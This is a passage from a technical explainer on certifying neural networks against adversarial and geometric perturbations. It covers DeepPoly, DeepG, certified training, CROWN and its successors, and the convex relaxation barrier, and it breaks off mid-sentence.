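Singh and colleagues tested DeepPoly on 13 network architectures for MNIST and CIFAR-10, the largest with 88,500 hidden units. On fully connected networks, it proved more properties than DeepZ and took less time. On convolutional networks, it was slower than DeepZ, and its advantage in precision was smaller and sometimes disappeared. Singh and colleagues also used DeepPoly to prove that a network classifies an image correctly at every angle in a range of rotations, which no earlier verifier had done for rotations that interpolate between pixels.

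### How the tests worked

The experiments used the first 100 test images of each dataset. Singh and colleagues left out images that a network misclassified, so verified robustness is the share of correctly classified images that a verifier proved robust. They trained some networks normally and others with PGD attacks or with DiffAI, which trains a network to keep its provable bounds tight. Verification ran on a 10-core desktop processor for the fully connected networks and on a 14-core server processor for the convolutional ones, so times are comparable between verifiers on the same network, but not between the two types of network.

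The first test added DeepPoly to the DeepZ paper's comparison of DeepZ, AI2 and Fast-Lin on FFNNSmall, the fully connected MNIST network with 610 hidden units. All four programs ran on a single processor core, because AI2's operations are hard to run in parallel. DeepPoly was the fastest and proved the most. The remaining tests compared parallel versions of DeepPoly and DeepZ.

### Fully connected networks

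The table gives verified robustness on the fully connected networks. The last column gives the largest speedup Singh and colleagues reported for each network at any ε.

| Dataset | Network | Hidden units | ε | DeepZ | DeepPoly | DeepPoly faster by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | FFNNMed | 1,810 | 0.01 | 46% | 69% | up to 4× |
| MNIST | FFNNBig | 4,106 | 0.01 | 58% | 79% | up to 2.5× |
| MNIST | FFNNSigmoid | 3,010 | 0.03 | 23% | 80% | over 2× |
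| MNIST | FFNNTanh | 3,010 | 0.015 | 1% | 94% | over 2× |
| CIFAR-10 | FFNNSmall | 610 | 0.001 | 42% | 65% | up to 7× |
| CIFAR-10 | FFNNMed | 1,810 | 0.001 | 33% | 53% | up to 5× |
| CIFAR-10 | FFNNBig | 7,178 | 0.001 | 64% | 84% | up to 4.5× |

DeepPoly leads by about 20 percentage points on each of the ReLU networks. Both verifiers analyzed the same weights and images, so differences in training or image choice can't explain the gap. The MNIST networks FFNNMed and FFNNBig had no defensive training, unlike the large networks in the DeepZ paper. The CIFAR-10 perturbations are again smaller than one colour step in an ordinary image file.

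Singh and colleagues also counted the hidden units whose computed interval included both negative and positive values. On FFNNSmall and FFNNMed for MNIST, DeepPoly had fewer of these than DeepZ at every ε. The number of ReLUs that are actually unstable depends only on the network and the input region, so the extra ones under DeepZ must be stable ReLUs whose computed intervals are too wide, like the ReLU for x7 in the two-input example.

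The gaps are much larger on the sigmoid and tanh networks, but these results don't fit well with the DeepZ paper, in which DeepZ proved 74% at ε = 0.03 on both kinds of network. The two papers probably used networks with different weights. If so, DeepPoly's 94% against DeepZ's 1% shows how badly DeepZ can do on a particular tanh network, and the typical difference may be much smaller.

The reason DeepPoly was faster is less clear. Both verifiers need a similar number of operations in the worst case, so part of the difference may come from the implementations. Both took longer on FFNNMed for CIFAR-10 than on the MNIST network with the same number of hidden units, because a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 input values and an MNIST image has 784.

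### Convolutional networks

On the large convolutional networks, all trained with DiffAI, DeepPoly took between 3 and 10 times as long as DeepZ.

| Dataset | Network | ε | DeepZ | DeepPoly | DeepZ time | DeepPoly time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | ConvBig | 0.1 | 97% | 97% | 5 s | 50 s |
| MNIST | ConvBig | 0.2 | 79% | 78% | 7 s | 61 s |
| MNIST | ConvBig | 0.3 | 37% | 43% | 17 s | 88 s |
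| MNIST | ConvSuper | 0.1 | 97% | 97% | 133 s | 400 s |
| CIFAR-10 | ConvBig | 0.006 | 50% | 52% | 39 s | 322 s |
| CIFAR-10 | ConvBig | 0.008 | 33% | 40% | 46 s | 331 s |

Singh and colleagues attribute the slower times to sparsity: most of the weights in a convolutional layer's matrix are zero. DeepZ goes through the network once, and at each layer it combines only the noise coefficients of the few neurons with non-zero weights. DeepPoly starts from an equally short expression, but it grows as back-substitution moves towards the input. With 4×4 filters that move one pixel at a time, a neuron depends on 16 values per channel in the previous layer, 49 in the one before and 100 in the one before that.

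DiffAI training probably leaves DeepZ with fewer noise symbols, but this can't be the main reason DeepPoly was slower than DeepZ. DeepPoly was also slower on the smaller ConvSmall networks that Singh and colleagues trained normally or with PGD.

Whether DeepZ or DeepPoly is more precise depends on the size of the perturbation. On the MNIST ConvSmall network trained with DiffAI, DeepZ proved slightly more than DeepPoly up to ε = 0.10, but at ε = 0.12 it proved only 53% to DeepPoly's 70%. On the CIFAR-10 version, DeepZ was also slightly ahead at ε = 0.008 and behind at 0.012. The paper's statement that DeepPoly is "always more precise" than the other programs is therefore too strong.

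DeepZ came out ahead only on networks trained with DiffAI. DiffAI's rules for the ReLU resemble DeepZ's more than DeepPoly's, so the training may have favoured weights that suit zonotopes. The gap on ConvBig, 79% against 78%, is also only about one image. The differences on CIFAR-10 may be small in absolute terms too. If the CIFAR-10 ConvBig network is the one on which Zhong and colleagues verified 31 of 100 images with DeepPoly at ε = 0.006, it classified only about 60 of the images correctly, and DeepPoly's lead at ε = 0.008 is about four images.

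Since a proof from either verifier is enough, it would make sense on a network like ConvBig to run DeepZ first and use DeepPoly only for the images DeepZ fails to verify.

### Proving robustness to rotation

Rotating an image changes many pixels by large amounts, but it changes them together. A rotation algorithm traces each pixel of the new image back to a point in the old one. That point usually lies between pixels, so the algorithm takes a weighted average of the four nearest pixels.

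Singh and colleagues tested the robustness of the FFNNSmall network on an MNIST image of the digit 3. They let each pixel change by up to 0.001, then let the image rotate by any angle between −45 and 65 degrees. They ran the rotation algorithm with intervals in place of numbers, which gave a lower and an upper bound for every pixel. They then used DeepPoly to try to prove that the network classifies every image within these bounds as a 3.

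The bounds can be improved in two ways. Dividing the range of angles into batches gives DeepPoly several smaller regions, all of which it must verify. Dividing each batch further makes its pixel bounds more accurate, because the interval analysis runs on each part separately before the results are combined into one box. "An Abstract Domain for Certifying Neural Networks" reports four attempts.

| Batches | Parts per batch | Time for pixel bounds | Time for DeepPoly | Result |
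|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 s | 1.9 s | not proved |
| 1 | 10,000 | 22.2 s | 1.8 s | not proved |
| 220 | 1 | 1.2 s | 5 min 51 s | not proved |
| 220 | 300 | 2 min 29 s | 5 min 30 s | proved |

Accurate pixel bounds were not enough in the second attempt, because a single box for all 110 degrees has to allow each pixel every value it takes at any angle. The box therefore includes images that no rotation produces, such as those in which some pixels have their values for −45 degrees and others have their values for 65 degrees.

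In the third attempt, each batch covered only half a degree, but the pixel bounds were too loose. The angle appears several times in the formula for a pixel, and interval arithmetic treats each appearance as varying independently. The resulting error is small when the interval is very narrow, so the fourth attempt divided each half degree into 300 parts, for a total of 66,000 interval analyses and 220 runs of DeepPoly. The whole proof took about eight minutes.

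The proof covers one image and a network with 610 hidden units. It shows that DeepPoly can handle rotations, but not how often it would succeed on other images.

### DeepG: bounds that follow the angle

Later that year, researchers at the same laboratory measured the success rate in *Certifying Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks* (Balunović, Baader et al., 2019). They tested a convolutional MNIST network with 9,618 neurons on rotations of up to 30 degrees in either direction. DeepPoly proved robustness for only 7.1% of the correctly classified images when its input was pixel intervals, and for 87.8% when it used the bounds from their new system, DeepG.

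DeepG gives each pixel a linear lower and upper bound in terms of the angle. All pixels then depend on the same variable, much as the neurons in a zonotope share noise symbols. Back-substitution can continue past the pixels to the angle, so the effects of different pixels can cancel. DeepG finds a lower bound in three steps:

1. It calculates the pixel's value at some randomly chosen angles. Linear programming then finds the line that stays below all of these values with the smallest average gap.
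2. It calculates how far the line could rise above the true value at the angles it didn't sample. To do this, it limits how quickly the pixel can change with the angle, and divides the range into smaller pieces until the limit is accurate enough.
3. It lowers the line by that amount, which makes the bound sound.

Balunović and colleagues illustrate this with one pixel and angles φ between 0 and π/4. At 0.1, 0.2, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.7, the pixel's values are 0.98, 0.97, 0.92, 0.79 and 0.44. The best line below these points is 1.07 − 0.9φ. The second step finds, with a tolerance of 0.02, that this line could be too high by up to 0.08, so lowering it by 0.1 gives the sound bound 0.97 − 0.9φ. As the number of samples grows and the tolerance shrinks, the bound approaches the best possible line.

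The method also works for translation, scaling, shearing and changes in brightness, separately or in combination. For translations of up to two pixels in each direction on MNIST, DeepG's bounds made it possible to prove robustness for 77% of the images, while intervals allowed no proofs. Balunović and colleagues also extended DeepPoly with rules for the additions and multiplications inside the transformations. For translations of up to a quarter of a pixel, this proved robustness for 14% of the images, compared with 90% for DeepG. Bounding each operation separately adds error each time, whereas DeepG bounds the whole transformation at once.

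Training also strongly affected these results. For the two-pixel translations, DeepG verified 12% of the images on a normally trained network and 46.5% on one trained with randomly shifted images. Combining the shifted images with PGD training raised the share to 77%. Combining them with DiffAI instead gave 66%, and DiffAI was the only training method with which intervals verified more than 1% of the images.

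### Faster successors

DeepG solves a separate optimization problem for each pixel, which is slow for large images. Yang, Laurel and colleagues (2022) chose speed over precision in *Provable Defense Against Geometric Transformations*. Their verifier runs on graphics processors (GPUs) and was 60 to 42,600 times faster than earlier ones, fast enough to use in training networks to resist geometric changes.

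In *Certified geometric robustness*, Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues (2026) found a faster way to compute DeepG's bounds. The team, from Airbus and the French aerospace laboratory ONERA, wants to verify networks that detect runways during landing. Their system, Super-DeepG, replaces the linear programming with a direct formula. The best line below the sampled values must touch at least one of them, because otherwise it could move up. Super-DeepG therefore calculates the best line through each sample and keeps the one with the smallest average gap. To make the line sound, it divides the range of angles into equal pieces and checks them all at once, instead of repeatedly dividing the worst piece. A GPU can do both steps for all pixels in parallel.

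For MNIST rotations of up to 30 degrees, split into one-degree intervals, DeepG and Super-DeepG both verified all 98 images that the network classified correctly. DeepG took 211 seconds per image and Super-DeepG took 0.4 seconds, 526 times faster. Part of this difference comes from the hardware, since DeepG ran on an older, ordinary processor. For CIFAR-10 rotations of up to 10 degrees, both verified 65 of the 74 correctly classified images. DeepG took about 40 minutes per image and Super-DeepG about 8 seconds.

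The extra speed can also improve precision, because it allows narrower intervals. On the MNIST network, intervals of six degrees gave proofs for only 86 of the 98 images. On TinyImageNet, which has larger images and more classes, Super-DeepG verified 18% of the test images for rotations of up to 5 degrees, in under 4 seconds each, using a network without geometric training. The verifier by Yang and colleagues verified 10% before it ran out of memory, although it was much faster on MNIST networks trained for it.

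### Why tighter bounds can make training worse

Singh and colleagues expected that using DeepPoly's rules in DiffAI would produce more robust networks. The rules give much tighter bounds than DiffAI's own and can run in parallel on a GPU.

Later experiments found the opposite. In *On the Paradox of Certified Training* (2021), Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues trained the same convolutional MNIST network with different kinds of bounds, then verified each version at ε = 0.3 with the kind used to train it. Interval bound propagation (IBP), the box domain, gave the best result. The tightness score in the table is the area under the curve of verified robustness against ε on a normally trained network, so a higher score means tighter bounds.

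| Bounds used in training | Tightness | Verified robustness |
|---|---|---|
| Intervals (IBP) | 0.73 | 86.8% |
| Hybrid zonotope (hBox) | 1.76 | 83.7% |
| CROWN-IBP | 2.15 | 75.4% |
| DeepZ | 3.00 | 69.8% |
| DeepPoly | 3.36 | 70.2% |

CROWN-IBP uses intervals for the hidden layers and back-substitution only for the outputs. The pattern was similar on three other datasets, although CROWN-IBP did slightly better than intervals on one fully connected network.

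With a perfect training algorithm, tighter bounds could not do worse than looser ones. Jovanović and colleagues prove this for any two methods where one is strictly tighter than the other. If the looser method can verify an image on some network, the tighter one can too, so its best possible result is at least as good. Their hybrid zonotopes are strictly tighter than intervals, yet they also did worse after training. The problem must therefore lie in how training searches for good weights.

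Training follows the gradient of the loss, which only describes how the loss changes nearby and does not reflect jumps in DeepPoly's bounds. The bounds can jump when a weight changes slightly, because the rule for an unstable ReLU switches between two lower lines. Jovanović and colleagues give an example with an output of max(0, x + w) + 1, where x lies between −1 and 1 and training adjusts w. The ReLU's input lies between w − 1 and w + 1. If w is at or just below 0, DeepPoly uses the lower line 0, and the lower bound of the output is 1. If w is just above 0, it uses the line x + w, and the bound is (w − 1) + 1 = w. The bound drops from 1 to almost 0 as w passes 0, although the true minimum is 1 on both sides. A large network can have such a jump at every ReLU.

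DeepZ's bounds have no jumps, because the slope u/(u − l) changes smoothly to 0 or 1 as a ReLU becomes stable. But they depend on the weights in a complicated way, because each slope is a ratio computed from bounds that depend on slopes from earlier layers. Jovanović and colleagues show that when the first layer's weights change, the output bounds are ratios of polynomials in the size of the change. For a network with two hidden layers of 200 neurons, their formula allows polynomials of degree up to 240,000. Such functions can have many local optima where training gets stuck. With intervals, the degree is at most 1, so the bounds are piecewise linear. DeepPoly has the same problem as DeepZ, and its bounds also jump.

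The main comparison can't show how much each property matters, because the methods differ in several ways. Jovanović and colleagues also ran a more controlled test that loosened the intervals before every ReLU. One version widened them by a fixed amount, and others widened them by at most that amount but added jumps. With the maximum widening set to 2, the version without jumps reached 73.4% on MNIST. A version with few jumps reached 78.3%, because its intervals were tighter on average. With 300 times as many jumps, the result fell to 24.9%, although the intervals were still tighter than in the version without jumps. This is good evidence that enough jumps can ruin training by themselves.

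Removing the jumps from DeepPoly didn't solve the problem. If it always uses the lower line y ≥ x for unstable ReLUs, it no longer switches between lines, but a new jump appears where the ReLU becomes always off. Using the same line for ReLUs that are always off removes this jump too, but makes the bounds much looser. Both versions did worse than the original. Jovanović and colleagues tried several other changes, but none did better than intervals.

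### Smoothing the loss

Balauca, Müller and colleagues (2024), in *Gaussian Loss Smoothing Enables Certified Training with Tight Convex Relaxations*, left DeepPoly's bounds unchanged and smoothed the loss instead. If L(θ) is the loss for the weights θ, they minimize its average over small random changes to the weights:

Lσ(θ) = E[L(θ + δ)], where δ is normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ.

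The average has no jumps, even if L does. Too little noise leaves the bad local optima in place, and too much removes the useful ones as well.

They estimated this average in two ways. One compares the loss at many pairs of weights, θ + δ and θ − δ. It needs no gradient but is too slow for all but small networks. The other averages the ordinary gradients at two randomly changed sets of weights. It is up to 40 times faster but isn't guaranteed to give the true gradient of the smoothed loss if L has jumps.

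The table shows results with the faster method on CIFAR-10 at ε = 2/255. MTL-IBP is a newer training method that minimizes a weighted average of the interval bound and the loss on images found by an attack. Balauca and colleagues verified all the networks with the same complete verifier. The percentages are shares of all test images.

| Network | Parameters | Training | Accuracy | Verified robustness |
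|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN5 | 281,000 | Intervals | 54.9% | 45.4% |
| CNN5 | 281,000 | MTL-IBP | 67.0% | 53.8% |
| CNN5 | 281,000 | DeepPoly | 65.4% | 53.2% |
| CNN5 | 281,000 | DeepPoly, smoothed | 67.9% | 54.9% |
| CNN5-L | 1.25 million | MTL-IBP | 70.6% | 56.4% |
| CNN5-L | 1.25 million | DeepPoly, smoothed | 72.6% | 59.3% |
| CNN7 | 17.2 million | MTL-IBP | 78.8% | 63.2% |

Smoothed DeepPoly training gave the best result on both of the smaller networks. Even without smoothing, DeepPoly did much better than plain intervals on CNN5, so the paradox doesn't hold in every setting. The perturbation here is small, while Jovanović and colleagues concentrated on large ones. At ε = 8/255, the results were closer to theirs. On a small three-layer network, plain interval training reached 25.7%, and DeepPoly with gradient-free smoothing about 22%.

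MTL-IBP still gave the best overall result because it can train CNN7. Computing DeepPoly's bounds during training takes too long on a network of that size even without smoothing, which only doubles the training time.

*Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) describes interval bounds as still the core of all recent state-of-the-art training methods. *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos, 2026) compared four of these methods on CNN7, including plain intervals, CROWN-IBP and MTL-IBP. It tested 300 combinations of settings for each method on each benchmark to find the best trade-offs between accuracy and verified robustness. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, each of the four methods achieved some of the best trade-offs, and the differences between them were modest. Plain intervals were among the best choices when accuracy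 on unchanged images mattered more than verified robustness.

Kaulen and colleagues concluded that progress on larger perturbations has stalled and that earlier studies had not tuned the older methods well enough. They also found that choosing settings on the test images, the usual practice, makes results look better than they are. Every method did worse when they chose the settings on separate images. They didn't test training with DeepPoly, but they verified the trained networks with α,β-CROWN, which computes the same kind of bounds.

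## CROWN and the precision limit of treating neurons one at a time

While the ETH group derived its bounds from program analysis, other researchers reached almost the same bounds by treating verification as an optimization problem. One of their methods, CROWN, encloses an unstable ReLU between the same two lines as DeepPoly. All these methods approximate each neuron separately. In February 2019, researchers at Microsoft and UCLA showed that this imposes a common limit on their precision.

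### Linear bounds from duality

Wong and Kolter (2017), in *Provable Defenses against Adversarial Examples via the Convex Outer Adversarial Polytope*, looked for the smallest value that the correct label's score minus another label's score can take in the region. If this minimum is positive for every other label, the network is robust. They replaced each unstable ReLU with the triangle around its graph. A lower bound on the minimum can then be found by solving a linear program, which means minimizing a linear expression subject to linear inequalities. This program has a variable for every neuron, and standard software would have to solve it once for each wrong label. That would be far too slow for training, where Wong and Kolter wanted to use the bound.

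They avoided the solver by using duality. Every linear program that minimizes an expression has a dual, a companion program that maximizes another expression. Any point that satisfies the dual's constraints gives a lower bound on the original minimum, even if it is not optimal. A verifier can therefore construct one such point directly instead of solving the optimization problem.

Wong and Kolter proved that a single backward pass through the network produces such a point. The pass starts with the coefficients of the score difference and multiplies them by each layer's weights, from last to first. At an unstable ReLU, it multiplies a negative coefficient by u/(u − l) and a positive one by a number α between 0 and 1. This is the same calculation as DeepPoly's back-substitution, where a negative coefficient requires the ReLU's upper line, which has slope u/(u − l), and a positive one requires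 a lower line y = αx.

Any α between 0 and 1 gives a sound bound. Wong and Kolter set it to u/(u − l), so that the pass multiplies by the same number regardless of the coefficient's sign. They trained a convolutional MNIST network to improve the bound, and proved that no L∞ perturbation of size 0.1 could raise its error above 5.82%. The PGD attack raised the error to 4.11%, so the bound was nearly tight. On a normally trained network, the attack raised the error to 81.68% and the bound was 100%, so the method did not prove robustness for any image.

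### Why Fast-Lin and DeepZ are equally precise

Fast-Lin followed in April 2018. Its developers didn't use duality but placed two parallel lines around each unstable ReLU:

λx ≤ y ≤ λ(x − l), with λ = u/(u − l).

*Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* notes that its procedure for bounding each layer matches Wong and Kolter's, although the two derivations are entirely different.

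DeepZ's rule from December 2018 describes the same strip. It sets y = λx + μ + μ·ε_new with μ = −λl/2. Since ε_new lies between −1 and 1, y lies between λx and λx + 2μ = λ(x − l).

DeepZ and Fast-Lin produce the same final bounds, although DeepZ carries its formulas forwards through the network and Fast-Lin substitutes backwards. Suppose the output of an unstable ReLU enters a later expression with total coefficient a. In DeepZ, the ReLU's error contributes aμ + aμ·ε_new, which ranges between 0 and 2aμ. Fast-Lin picks one of the two lines according to the sign of a, and that line contributes either 0 or 2aμ, the two ends of DeepZ's range. Both lines have slope λ, so the choice between them doesn't affect the coefficients of earlier neurons. The two methods therefore compute the same interval for every neuron in one layer, use the same λ for the next ReLUs, and agree through the whole network.

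For example, in the two-input network from the DeepPoly paper, Fast-Lin's lower bound for x7 is 0.5x3 + 0.5x4, which simplifies to x1 and is at least −1. Its lower bound for the final difference, x13, is 0.75x1 + 1, which is at least 0.25. DeepZ found the same two numbers. This explains why DeepZ and Fast-Lin proved the same number of properties in the DeepZ paper's experiment.

The Fast-Lin experiments also gave an early sign that better lines alone might not help much. On an MNIST network with three layers of 20 neurons, the researchers measured the largest L∞ perturbation that each method could prove harmless, averaged over 100 images.

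| Method | Average proved perturbation |
|---|---|
| Fast-Lin | 0.0229 |
| Linear program with the full triangle at every neuron | 0.0246 |
| Reluplex (exact) | 0.0682 |

The triangle has half the area of Fast-Lin's strip, but using it improved the result by only 7%. The exact value was almost three times as large.

### CROWN and DeepPoly

Zhang, Weng and colleagues published CROWN in *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* in November 2018, two months before DeepPoly. They dropped Fast-Lin's requirement that the two lines be parallel. CROWN keeps the upper line and uses y ≥ ax as the lower one, with a = 1 if u ≥ |l| and a = 0 otherwise. This choice minimizes the area between the lower line and the ReLU, while DeepPoly minimizes the area between its upper and lower lines. Since the upper line is fixed, both criteria select the same lower line.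 Both methods then substitute backwards to the inputs in the same way, so on a fully connected ReLU network they compute the same bounds, apart from rounding and ties.

A tie occurs when u = |l|. DeepPoly then uses the lower line y ≥ 0, and CROWN uses y ≥ x. Exact ties are unlikely in a trained network, but the DeepPoly paper's example has two, and the proof for that network fails with CROWN's choice, though neither choice is better in general.

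Dropping the parallel lines gave CROWN clearly better bounds than Fast-Lin. On an MNIST network with four layers of 1,024 neurons, the average L∞ perturbation proved safe rose by 21%, from 0.0082 to 0.0100. On a CIFAR-10 network with seven such layers, it rose by 26%, from 0.0013 to 0.0017. The running time roughly doubled, from 1.5 to 3.6 seconds per image on MNIST and from 9 to 17 seconds on CIFAR-10, as expected, because Fast-Lin's parallel lines give the upper and lower bounds the same coefficients, whereas CROWN has to compute two sets.

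CROWN and DeepPoly differ more on sigmoid and tanh. If the input interval includes zero, CROWN's upper line passes through the curve's left endpoint and is tangent to the curve further right. This line is closer than DeepPoly's to the middle of the curve, but it can lie above the curve at the right endpoint, where DeepPoly's line meets it. In the sigmoid example by Zhang, Wu and colleagues, which compares these two kinds of lines, only DeepPoly's proved the network robust. If all inputs have the same sign, CROWN uses the chord on one side and allows any tangent on the other, and DeepPoly's lines are one of these options.

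| | CROWN | DeepPoly |
|---|---|---|
| Published | November 2018 | January 2019 |
| Background | optimization | program analysis |
| Lower line if u = \|l\| | y ≥ x | y ≥ 0 |
| Other functions with their own rules | sigmoid, tanh, arctan | sigmoid, tanh, max pooling |
| Networks tested | fully connected | fully connected and convolutional |
| Perturbations tested | L1, L2 and L∞ | L∞ and rotation |

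Zhang and colleagues also tested a version of CROWN that uses quadratic curves instead of lines on small two-layer networks. They wrote CROWN in Python using standard numerical libraries, while the ETH group built DeepPoly into its own verification software. DeepPoly accounts for floating-point rounding, which *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (Salman, Yang and colleagues, 2019) lists as a distinctive feature of DeepZ and DeepPoly.

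The difference in supported layers didn't last. According to *The Second International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2021)* (2021), CROWN's successor library, auto_LiRPA, supports convolutional, residual and recurrent networks as well as Transformers. Later papers usually credit both lines of work. Xu and colleagues place CROWN and DeepPoly in one family, linear relaxation based perturbation analysis (LiRPA), and *Beta-CROWN* (2021) lists results for the two methods in a single column labelled "CROWN/DeepPoly".

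### α-CROWN: choosing the slope by optimization

CROWN and DeepPoly choose each lower line without considering the property to be proved. Xu and colleagues instead treat the slopes of these lines as variables and adjust them to improve the final bound, a method now known as α-CROWN. This required no new proof of soundness because DeepPoly's proof already covers every slope α between 0 and 1.

In the earlier example, a neuron computes y − x/2, where y = max(0, x) and x lies between −2 and 2. Its lower bound is −2·|α − 0.5|, so an optimizer that starts at α = 0 can follow the gradient to α = 0.5, where the bound is exact.

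A real network has one such variable for every unstable ReLU. α-CROWN computes the bound by back-substitution, calculates the gradient for all the slopes at once, takes a small step, and then sets any slope below 0 to 0 and any slope above 1 to 1. It can stop at any time because the bound is sound at every step. It runs on a GPU, and Xu and colleagues estimate that it is 10 to 100 times faster than solving a linear program.

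If the intervals for the hidden neurons stay fixed, the best slopes give the same bound as the linear program with triangles. But α-CROWN can also tighten those intervals, which the linear program keeps fixed. For example, suppose a verifier is computing an upper bound on x9 − x7 in the two-input network, where x9 = max(0, x7). The true difference is always 0, because x7 is a sum of two ReLU outputs and is never negative.

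CROWN's tie rule initially sets α = 1 for both ReLUs in the first hidden layer, which puts x7 between −2 and 3. A linear program with this interval gives an upper bound of 1.2 for x9 − x7. With a general α for both ReLUs, x7 is at least −2α and the upper bound on x9 − x7 is 2α, so CROWN's initial bound of 2 is worse than the linear program's. As the optimizer lowers α to 0, the interval for x7 shrinks to [0, 3], x7's ReLU becomes stable, and the bound falls to 0. The linear program could do the same only if it also treated the interval as a variable, which would make it nonlinear.

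Xu and colleagues used these bounds for branch and bound, splitting on unstable ReLUs and processing hundreds of cases in parallel. On the deepest of three CIFAR-10 networks, their verifier averaged 82 seconds per property, compared with 1,846 seconds for the best verifier that used linear programs. The share of properties that timed out after an hour fell from 18.4% to 1.6%. Some of the improvement came from the GPU. Another GPU method that avoids linear programs took 230 seconds on the same network, and about as long as α-CROWN on the hardest properties of a smaller one.

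Splitting with these bounds is not complete by itself, because nothing in the method tests whether a combination of cases is possible. The verifier may fail to rule out a case where one ReLU is on and another is off, even though no input produces that combination. Xu and colleagues therefore used linear programs for the cases that remained. β-CROWN made these linear programs mostly unnecessary. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026) explains that β-CROWN adds a second set of variables, β, that carry the conditions from the splits into the back-substitution. The verifier then optimizes α and β together.

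### What two neurons lose

Optimizing the lower slopes can't remove every error. In the two-input network, the first hidden layer computes

x5 = max(0, x1 + x2) and x6 = max(0, x1 − x2),

where x1 and x2 lie between −1 and 1. The largest possible value of x5 + x6 is 2. DeepPoly's upper bound is 3, and α-CROWN's is also 3 because only the upper lines matter here. Even the linear program with full triangles gives 3.

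The program reaches 3 at the input (1, 0), where each triangle allows an output of 1.5 instead of 1. The point (1, 1.5) lies on the upper side of the triangle, three quarters of the way from the corner (−2, 0) to the corner (2, 2). Any convex shape that contains both corners also contains the line between them, so no convex relaxation of a single neuron can exclude this point.

Using a separate triangle for each neuron loses precision for the pair. The first sum reaches 2 only at the input (1, 1), where the second sum is 0, so the two neurons can never both be at their upper corners. Two separate triangles can't express this. The inequality x5 + x6 ≤ 2, which involves both neurons, would remove the error.

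### The convex relaxation barrier

Salman and colleagues showed that this loss is common to a large class of verifiers, including every method that encloses each activation function separately in a convex shape and then bounds the output using only those shapes. No method in the class can give a better bound than an exact solver obtains for the same network and property when every shape is as small as possible. For a ReLU, the smallest such shape is the triangle. They call this limit the *convex relaxation barrier*. It applies to Fast-Lin, DeepZ, CROWN and DeepPoly.

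They also proved that taking the dual of the original problem, without enclosing the activations first, gives the same best bound as enclosing them, provided that no two neurons in an activation layer share an input. ReLU, sigmoid and tanh layers satisfy this condition, as does max pooling with rectangles that don't overlap.

α-CROWN stays within the limit too. It can beat a linear program whose intervals come from a cheaper method. But the barrier refers to a program that also uses the tightest possible intervals, each of which comes from a linear program of its own.

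Salman and colleagues computed these optimal bounds to find out how much the barrier matters in practice. They solved two linear programs for each hidden neuron, one for each end of its interval, and one more for each wrong label. The experiments ran on a cluster of 1,000 machines and took more than 22 years of processor time. The researchers also ran Wong and Kolter's fast method for comparison, along with an exact solver based on mixed-integer linear programming (MILP), in which some variables must be whole numbers. MILP can represent a ReLU exactly by using a variable that is 0 when the ReLU is off and 1 when it is on.

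The table gives results for MNIST networks with two hidden layers of 100 neurons. The robust error is the share of test images that the network misclassifies or that have an adversarial example within ε. The exact solver had an hour for each image and didn't always finish, so in two rows it gives only a range. The last two columns are the upper bounds from the other methods.

| Training | ε | True robust error | Optimal triangle bound | Wong and Kolter's fast bound |
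|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.02 | 10.2–13.5% | 26.4% | 35.1% |
| PGD attacks | 0.1 | 16.3–34.4% | 61.6% | 71.3% |
| Wong and Kolter's | 0.1 | 14.5% | 17.2% | 18.3% |
| Wong and Kolter's | 0.3 | 59.9% | 60.2% | 66.9% |

The optimal bound removed at most two fifths of the fast method's excess error on the normally trained network, and at most about a quarter on the network trained with PGD attacks. The barrier is therefore an obstacle on networks not trained for verification. On the network trained to keep its bounds tight, the optimal bound came within three percentage points of the true error at ε = 0.1 and within half a point at ε = 0.3. Salman and colleagues point out that the barrier need not prevent researchers from training provably robust networks.

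A second experiment measured the largest perturbation each method could prove harmless. On MNIST networks with normal or PGD training, the smallest perturbation found by an attack was 1.5 to 5 times as large as the one proved harmless. On CIFAR-10, the ratio was 1.5 to 2. This evidence is weaker because it covers only ten images per dataset and a better attack might have found smaller perturbations.

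Neither experiment shows how close CROWN and DeepPoly come to the limit. The fast method in the comparison uses parallel lines, as Fast-Lin and DeepZ do. CROWN's bounds are usually tighter, so an exact solver would probably improve on them by less than the last column suggests.

### Getting past the barrier

The ETH group had already begun to combine its domains with exact solvers. *Boosting Robustness Certification of Neural Networks* (Singh, Gehr and colleagues, 2019) presented RefineZono, which runs DeepZ and uses MILP to tighten the intervals of selected neurons. An exact solver handles all earlier neurons together, so the barrier doesn't apply. A tighter interval may show that a ReLU is stable, and if not, it still gives a smaller parallelogram.

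Singh and colleagues illustrate this with a network whose inputs, x1 and x2, lie between 0 and 1. Its second hidden layer depends on x1 + x2 − max(0, x1 − x2), which is never negative. DeepZ allows values down to −0.5 because its parallelogram for the ReLU is too large. At the output, DeepZ finds that the first score is at least 1.65 and the second at most 3.6, so it can't prove that the first is always higher. Subtracting the scores before bounding them also fails, because the lower bound on the difference is −0.45. After MILP corrects the error in the second hidden layer and linear programs tighten the output intervals, the first score is at least 3.25 and the second at most 3.

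MILP becomes slower with each layer because the solver must handle more ReLUs. RefineZono therefore uses it only in the early layers, then switches to linear programs and finally to plain DeepZ. Within a layer, it prioritizes neurons with wide intervals and large outgoing weights. It can also stop the solver early, because the solver always has a sound bound available. RefineZono verified images on a network with nine layers of 200 neurons in 14 minutes, while an earlier MILP verifier didn't finish in several days. DeepPoly, however, takes only a few seconds on a network of that shape.

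The group's next verifiers, kPoly and PRIMA, add inequalities that involve several neurons, such as x5 + x6 ≤ 2. Finding these inequalities is the slow part, because the verifier has to compute a convex hull in a space with an input and an output dimension for each neuron involved. kPoly computes exact hulls for small groups of ReLUs. *PRIMA* (Müller, Makarchuk and colleagues, 2021) replaced them with faster approximations and extended the method to other activation functions. It verified up to 14% more images than earlier methods on ReLU networks, up to 30% more on sigmoid networks and up to 34% more on tanh networks. It also verified a network for autonomous driving in a few minutes.

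A verifier can even pass the barrier while still treating neurons one at a time. The triangle describes a ReLU's output in terms of a single number, its weighted sum. *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020) uses tighter inequalities for a single neuron, which take the separate inputs of the sum into account. In the two-neuron example, inequalities of this kind are

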